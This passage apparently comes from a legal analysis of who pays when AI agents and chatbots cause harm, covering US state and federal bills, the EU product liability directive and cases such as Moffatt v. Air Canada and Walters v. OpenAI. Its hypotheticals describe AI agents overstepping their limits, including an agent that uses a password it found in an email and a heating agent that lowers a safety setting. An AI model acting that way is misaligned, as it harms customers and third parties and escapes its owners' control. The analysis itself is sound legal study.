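Read literally, the rule makes owners and users strictly liable. The wholesaler would have to compensate the customer who had the freezer, even if it had tested the agent carefully. Its finance manager might also have to pay, because he was the user who directed the agent. But under another section, an owner's failure to guard against "foreseeable risk" may amount to negligence, and that provision would be unnecessary if owners were liable regardless of fault. A court might therefore decide that "responsibility" means only that a human or a company must answer for the harm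 under the usual rules.

The drafting is uneven in other places. The definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a developer protected by one clause could be liable as an owner under another. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that nobody specifically programmed. Most autonomy claims concern such behaviors, but the bill never uses the term again. Under a clearer clause, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself excuse its owner or developer.

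The bill is still in a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless both chambers pass it first.

Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" died in May 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025). Representative Miller reintroduced it for 2026 as the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746*, and senators introduced their own versions. Like Ohio's bill, these bills would deny AI systems personhood, marriage, property and corporate office. But LegiPlex's *Missouri 2026 Regular Session* (2026) describes one Senate version as holding developers, as well as owners, accountable for any direct or indirect harm. Under that version, the developer of the wholesaler's agent would not have the protection that Ohio's bill offers.

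The Missouri bills got further than Ohio's. A House committee approved Miller's bill 9 to 0 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and a Senate committee added the act to a wider AI bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*. Neither bill passed. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the only AI provision passed in the 2026 session was a ban on advertising AI systems as able to provide therapy.

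### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide, settling whether software counts as a product, which California left open. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue.

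Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a plaintiff could rely on a reasonable alternative design. The developer of the wholesaler's agent would then have to explain why, for example, it had not made the agent ask permission before using a password it found in an email. Saying that the agent had decided on its own to use the password would not answer that question.

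The bill is more lenient toward deployers than Ohio's. If the customer sued both the wholesaler and a solvent developer, the court would dismiss the wholesaler from the federal claim unless the wholesaler had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. The wholesaler would be liable in the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It could then seek repayment from the developer, but would recover little if the developer was insolvent.

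The bill would leave stronger state protections in place and apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred before then. According to BillTrack50, it was referred to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and has not moved since.

Newer proposals deal with agents directly. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause. The freight company is one such third party because it never bought or used the agent that entered its system. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a separate bill on hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for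 their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws by statute, but it has not done so. The Trump administration has tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against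 it.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Most of that law is state law, so a federal override broad enough to include it would remove the law they want to rely on. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents address who pays for the damage when an AI agent goes rogue.

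The bills in Congress differ in how much state law they would displace. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users. California's section 1714.46 should survive because it concerns defenses in civil suits. Utah's consumer provision is even more likely to survive because it mainly affects businesses that deploy AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee on July 23.

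Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Because Section 1714.46 applies specifically to AI, the override might displace it but leave ordinary negligence law in place. An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, also proposed a duty of care, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would let states offer greater protection.

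The bills that Congress has not passed will lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress begins with a Democratic majority in the House. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that displaces only weaker state laws. For many AI rules, it would be hard to decide which laws are weaker. A rule that only takes an argument away from defendants would be easier to classify, since it can hardly protect plaintiffs less than having no rule.

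## The European Union's product liability rules

On October 20, 2020, more than three years before Utah passed its law, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law barring the autonomy claim. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, so it attached a full draft to its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The Commission never proposed the bar. The European Union (EU) instead rewrote its product liability rules, which start to apply on December 9, 2026. The new rules do not forbid the autonomy claim, but they leave the maker of an AI system few ways to benefit from it.

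### What Parliament wanted

Parliament's draft dealt with operators, a term that covered both businesses that run an AI system and benefit from it, like the catering wholesaler, and companies that continuously supply the system's data and technical support. Parliament compared operators to car owners. It also anticipated that an operator might argue that the harm was outside its control because "an autonomous operation" of the system had caused it.

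Under Article 4, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. They could not have escaped liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake, would have excused them. A system was high-risk if it was on an official list and could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Unpredictability tends to help a defendant in negligence cases, but under the draft it was a reason to impose strict liability. In return, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Operators would have had to carry insurance.

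Article 8 covered all other systems. Operators would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, usually by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every update. They could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Article 8 was clearer than California's section 1714.46 because it specified what would excuse an operator, and lack of foreseeability was not among the excuses. The wholesaler would have struggled to meet the monitoring requirement because it had left its agent alone for a weekend.

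### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that concentrated on making fault easier to prove. It left out both the strict liability and the bar. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* reports that, under the main provisions, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions.

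The presumption concerned the link between a defendant's carelessness and the AI system's output. A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant was careless and that the output caused the harm. But if the carelessness had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. This would have helped the customer with the broken freezer, who could not show that better testing would have prevented the agent's mistake.

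The Commission was still revising the proposal in July 2024, when it circulated a version that gave more responsibility to companies deploying AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Seven months later it announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, complained of a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", in a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Some lawmakers and governments tried to revive the proposal, but the Commission had formally withdrawn it by the end of July 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching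 of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025).

Deployers therefore remain subject to the fault rules of 27 countries and can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what their agent did. Developers' legal position has changed much more.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text read "after 9 December", which would have left products released on December 9 under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

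The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, final text before signature) treats software as a product. California's statute left that question open. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

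The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The maker of the cooking chatbot could argue that its wrong answer about the mushroom was also information. The user would reply that he is suing over the program that composed the answer. His argument seems stronger, since the recitals' examples are files with fixed content, but the directive does not settle the point.

A business that merely uses AI does not become a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. She is liable for her mistakes, but under the existing rules. The same is true of the wholesaler, unless it built the agent, put its own name on it or substantially modified it.

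### Learning, updates and control

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

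Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. This is the closest the directive comes to Parliament's bar. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and under Article 7 a product's ability to learn is one of several circumstances considered in deciding whether it is defective. An injured person must still show that the product was less safe than the public could expect.

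The new directive also changes the date at which a court judges a product's safety. The 1985 directive used the date the product went into circulation. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that date, the new directive uses the date on which control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. An agent that runs on its developer's servers may never leave the developer's control.

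### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which for an AI agent might mean a readable account of what it did and when, instead of a huge file of raw logs.

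If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's duty of human oversight could be such a rule. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The most useful presumption in AI cases is for claimants who still face "excessive difficulties" after the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and who does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand either.

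The company can rebut all of these presumptions. But if it tells the court that nobody can explain why its agent acted as it did, it has largely conceded that the claimant faces excessive difficulties.

### An agent that learns to save on hot water

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs a home's heating and hot water as cheaply as it can. A retired teacher buys it in January 2027. At first it keeps her hot water tank at 60°C, which kills the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. The agent keeps learning from her bills and complaints, and by autumn it has lowered the tank to 40°C because she does not complain at that temperature. She catches the disease and spends three weeks in the hospital. The company proves that the agent had a safe setting when it left the company and that no employee told it to change that setting.

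In effect, the company is arguing that the defect arose later. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves this was probably so, unless the defect comes from software within its control. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms. The defense fails because the company can update the agent over the internet.

The company might then raise the development risk defense, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available was not enough to find it, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defense should fail too, because engineers have long known that these bacteria grow in lukewarm tanks, and the company could probably have found the behavior by running the agent in simulated houses for a simulated year.

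The defense might succeed if the agent had lowered the temperature only because of an odd interaction with another company's software that no known test would have revealed. The result would depend on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is that particular behavior, nobody could have discovered it, but if it is the agent's freedom to change a safety setting at all, the company knew about it from the start. Courts face a similar choice in negligence when they decide how broadly to describe a foreseeable harm. Recital 32 supports the broad description. But a court that always adopted it would make the defense almost useless to makers of learning systems, even though nothing in Article 11 excludes them.

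The rules also leave unclear when the defect must have been undiscoverable. Article 11 refers to the time of sale "or" the period of the manufacturer's control, so the company may argue that it needs to prove only that the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the company must have been unable to discover the defect throughout that period. On that reading, fifty complaints about lukewarm water in July would make the defense hard to sustain in October.

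The argument that the agent changed by itself is stronger if the company has lost control of it. The company may have sold the agent on a device with no internet connection and no way to update it. It could then argue that the defect arose after the sale, although the teacher would answer that the agent was already defective when she bought it, because it was free to lower the temperature. Or a heating engineer may have retrained the agent to save even more, without the company's consent and in a form that the company can no longer update. If the change was substantial, the engineer counts as the manufacturer of the altered agent, and the company can attribute the defect to the retraining.

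Under Article 13, a company whose product was defective could not reduce its liability by blaming a hacker or another third party, though that argument might help in a negligence case. The teacher's own carelessness can reduce the company's liability, for instance if she ignored an update that would have fixed the problem. A contract term disclaiming liability for the agent's "autonomous behavior" would have no effect on her claim.

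A company that insists its agent had changed a great deal could prolong its own liability. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. Under the recitals, however, continuous learning can amount to a "substantial modification", and the altered product counts as newly supplied from the date of the change. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's risk assessment, and also increases or alters the danger. A company that says nobody foresaw the change therefore helps prove that the ten-year period has restarted. A later modification may also bring an agent sold before December 2026 under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

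### Losses that the directive does not cover

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. They cannot claim for pure economic loss, which is lost money without any injury or damage to property or data. They also cannot claim for an invasion of privacy or discrimination by itself.

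In the wholesaler's case, the packaging supplier, the freight firm and the customer could not use the EU's product liability directive against the agent's developer. The first two are companies, and the customer lost only the price of a repair. The delivery driver who broke her hip on the unlit loading dock could sue, because the directive covers injuries at work.

The line between private and professional losses can be odd. If a defective agent overheats a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for both work and family photos, she can claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it. A company whose database an agent deletes can claim nothing under the directive. Parliament's 2020 draft would at least have covered damage to a company's property.

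People and companies with excluded losses can still sue in contract or under national fault rules, which the directive leaves in place.

### National laws

The 27 member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky writes that its parliament passed the new act on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

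The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone in Vienna who buys a defective AI agent in mid-December may have to rely on Austria's 1988 act, which the courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive permits it. But the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make the presumption for "excessive difficulties" easier to obtain. Reed Smith's lawyers think courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

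The directive lets states drop the defense for undiscoverable defects, under certain conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that nine states have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has long excluded the defense, and its draft continues to do so. The heating company could therefore argue in a German court that no science could have revealed what its agent would learn, but a Finnish court would hold it liable even if that were true.

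## Companies sued over what their chatbots said

A chatbot's false statement usually harms someone's finances or reputation, and the EU's directive covers neither kind of harm on its own. Courts in Canada, China, the United States and Germany have decided such cases under older rules on careless statements, promises and defamation. The companies lost in Canada and Germany and won in China and the United States. No court accepted that a chatbot is answerable for its own words, but in the two cases the companies won, it helped them that no human had written the words.

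### An airline's refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied within a week and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt got no refund.

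In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

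The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers' paraphrase of the airline's argument, though commentators often quote it as the airline's own words. The argument he reported also covered human staff, and the airline gave no reason for it. If it were right, no company would be liable for what its clerks tell customers. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a well-argued claim that a chatbot acted on its own.

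Attributing the chatbot's words to the airline was not enough to prove negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt also had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. Rivers found the airline careless, noting that it had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or check one against the other. That is a good reason to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but it shows little about what the airline had done to keep the chatbot accurate.

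Similar reasoning could help the catering wholesaler's customer with the broken freezer. The agent's message about her warranty conflicted with the wholesaler's records, and that might be enough to show carelessness, at least if the wholesaler offered no evidence of its precautions.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He made two C$10 addition errors, so by his own figures the damages should have been C$20 higher. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written material alone. The airline relied on contract terms that it did not submit. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Winners can enforce the tribunal's orders through the provincial court, but courts do not have to follow its reasoning.

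### A promise to pay for mistakes

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the chatbot replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,000), in City News Service's translation. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, asking for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, he argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot's promise was binding.

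The court rejected both arguments. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) dates the judgment to December 29, 2025, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed. According to the magazine Sixth Tone, the court rejected the argument about the promise because an AI has no "civil subject status" and so cannot make a binding expression of intent by itself, and because the developer had not authorized the AI to express intent on the company's behalf.

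Rivers and the Hangzhou court both assumed that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody had made the promise. The two results are compatible, because a company can give out false information through carelessness alone, but a promise generally binds a company only if it made the promise or appeared to.

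Taken alone, the Hangzhou court's first reason goes too far. An airline could use it to disown any fare its booking software quoted, yet courts have long enforced contracts that software made. The second reason is better. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares gives customers grounds to believe the answers, much as Edison's record company gave singers grounds to believe the representative it sent to hire them. The developer of a general chatbot has usually done nothing to suggest that the chatbot can commit the company to paying for wrong answers. Liang might have had a case if the developer had advertised a guarantee.

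The developer's liability for the false information depended on whether it had been careful. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault and actual harm, and he failed to do so. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports the court's warning that strict liability could hinder innovation. Gowling WLG's lawyers describe the Chinese approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". The EU directive treats software as a product, but it would not have helped Liang because any loss he had was financial.

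### An accusation that its only reader did not believe

Mark Walters, who hosts two American radio programs on gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia over a false summary that ChatGPT gave his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist. On May 3, 2023, Riehl pasted into ChatGPT parts of a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT summarized them correctly. Riehl then started a new session and gave it only a web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the document, but he kept asking, and it eventually summarized a complaint that did not exist, in which the foundation's chief executive, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, confirmed within 90 minutes that this was false.

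At first OpenAI disputed that it had said anything. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) argued that the terms of use made Riehl the owner and author of the output, so ChatGPT had not "published" the accusation to him, any more than a spellchecker publishes to a writer. The memorandum also qualified a reference to ChatGPT's statements with the phrase "to the extent software 'makes' statements at all".

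OpenAI blamed the user, whereas Air Canada, as Rivers read its defense, had blamed the chatbot. OpenAI's argument fits someone who asks for a draft of his own letter, but it fits Riehl poorly because he wanted to know what someone else's lawsuit said. In January 2024, the court refused to dismiss the case.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reduced the argument about publication to a footnote and argued mainly that the company had given warnings and was not at fault. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI argued that Walters had to identify particular people at the company with that state of mind, and that nobody there had drafted, reviewed or known about the output. In another footnote, the company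 said it was "highly unlikely" that he could ever prove malice, because the statements were "a computer output".

Walters replied that OpenAI was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a story while admitting it may be untrue, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He argued that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability.

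On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Riehl had received repeated warnings from ChatGPT that it made mistakes, had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers before, and did not believe this one.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, though. An employer who had asked ChatGPT about Walters before offering him a job would have seen the same warnings, but would have had no copy of the real complaint and no friendship with Walters to raise suspicion. Cason's ruling leaves it unclear whether the warnings alone would protect OpenAI in that case. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if warnings alone are enough, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

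Cason's second ground was that Walters could not prove even negligence, the fault a private person would have to show. He had argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would invent facts. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, making a developer liable for every error however careful it had been. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, she found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because of its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and its "robust and recurrent warnings".

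Walters had not challenged OpenAI's expert on these points, so the finding may not apply when the plaintiff also calls an expert. Goldman also objects that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a more favorable comment in June 2025, arguing that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' problems.

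Cason also found no actual malice. According to a Dallas Bar Association (2026) article, OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts was not enough, because Walters had to prove that the company knew this output was false. Walters also could not recover damages, because he admitted that the output had not harmed him and he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

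### Two German injunctions

In August 2025 the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user's post with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that Grok said got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. It does not even have the tax privileges of a charity, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

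On September 23, the Hamburg regional court (Landgericht, or LG) issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a claim Grok had posted about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges held that xAI was responsible for the claim, even though an AI had written it, because xAI had adopted Grok's posts as its own by presenting them on its account. Since the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to produce evidence that it was true, and it submitted none. The judges also thought that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. In a Georgia case, OpenAI's warnings had the opposite effect, giving users reason to put less weight on its chatbot's statements.

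A second German court went into more detail in May 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of one of two related publishing companies in Munich. The companies found that this search produced an AI-written overview beginning with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices and subscription traps, and linked it to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article about somebody else.

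Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine is liable for its search results only once it learns of an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), the judges refused to extend that rule to Google's AI overviews, which made new statements in their own words and under their own headings. Google had introduced the AI, only Google could influence its algorithms, and Google could check an overview against its source pages. The judges noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over statements that were unlawful but not obviously so, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

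Google also argued that users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the links. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link, and that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable. A prominent warning might have weakened this last point, but probably not the newspaper comparison.

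The absence of a human author even counted against Google. The claim about dubious practices was legally an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but the judges gave this protection less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. They granted most of the injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

### Attribution, fault and knowledge

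The five decisions differ in whether the court attributed the words to the company and in whether the claimant had to prove fault.

| Case | Whose statement | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The airline's | Required, and found on thin evidence | Damages of C$650.88 |
| Liang's case, Hangzhou | The promise was not the developer's | Required for the false information, not proved | Claim dismissed |
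| Walters v. OpenAI | Left open | Required, not proved | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Campact's case, Hamburg | xAI's | Not required | Injunction |
| The publishers' case, Munich | Google's | Not required | Injunction on most points |

The German claimants sought orders to stop the statements, which a German court can grant without finding fault. Damages in Germany generally require intention or negligence. Walters sought damages, and an injunction would have done little for him because he and Riehl had tried to reproduce the accusation and failed. The German and American results may therefore differ as much because of the remedies sought as because of any disagreement about AI.

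In Georgia, an argument close to the autonomy claim partly succeeded. OpenAI's expert testified that predicting and preventing every error of this kind was nearly impossible, and that no developer could check the accuracy of every answer as ChatGPT produced it. On negligence, however, this testimony was only part of OpenAI's defense. Air Canada's chatbot wrote its answer without human involvement too, and the airline lost because it offered no evidence of care. The task also matters, because an airline can check a chatbot's answers against its own refund policy much more easily than OpenAI can check ChatGPT's answers against every fact about everyone.

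Actual malice, by contrast, depends on what people at the company knew. A developer that had tested nothing could still argue that nobody there had seen the statement, and it would probably win against a public figure unless it had deliberately avoided learning the truth. California's section 1714.46 would probably not have stopped OpenAI from making this argument, because it denies something Walters had to prove. Utah's bar on blaming generative AI for a "violative statement" would not have helped him either, because it covers only certain consumer statutes.

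A company's argument that nobody there knew a statement was false becomes weaker once someone complains. Walters did not complain to OpenAI before he sued. The Munich publishers complained to Google in February 2026, by email and again through its online form, and about three weeks later Google asked them for more information. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after such a complaint. Google would have lost even then, because it had not compared the overview with its sources after the publishers complained. An American public figure who sent OpenAI proof that an accusation was false, and then saw ChatGPT repeat the accusation, would have a better case than Walters had, but might still have to show that somebody at the company had read the complaint.

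## Contracts made by software without a human present

When two programs make a contract with each other, no person on either side has agreed to that particular deal. Fu observes in *Algorithmic Contracts* that this stretches contract law, which was built for agreements between two people. Courts enforce such contracts anyway, but it is harder to decide when a party can escape a deal that its software should never have made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with programs that had traded a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price, around midnight, with nobody watching.

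### Thirteen trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning it constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program called Quoter set the prices of these offers by reading prices on other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the software found too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

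On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting offers. The alert that should have warned staff was off. Over the next six days, the exchange ran low on offers. On April 19, its software calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best prices available, which were B2C2's.

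In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether would have cost about 12 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether customers could afford such purchases, and it spent roughly 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's customer agreement that made a completed order "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that Quoine had not given customers enough notice to make the statement part of the agreement. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had made them by mistake.

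### What the programmer knew

In February 2020, four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They accepted that nobody had known the trades would happen or at what price, but held that this did not prevent a contract. They relied partly on an English case from 2007, in which software issued insurance policies on criteria the insurers set in advance. The policies bound the insurers even though the insurers did not know about each one when the software issued it.

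Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply to software. As two academics quoted in the judgment pointed out, a trader who does not know a contract exists cannot know it contains a mistake, so anyone who traded by algorithm might be immune from the rules.

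According to the majority, a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to take advantage of that. The court should consider the programmer's knowledge and intent from the writing of the program until the contract is made. A trader who discovers the other side's mistake after the program is written, and leaves it running to profit from the mistake, cannot argue in defence that the program was written without that knowledge or intent.

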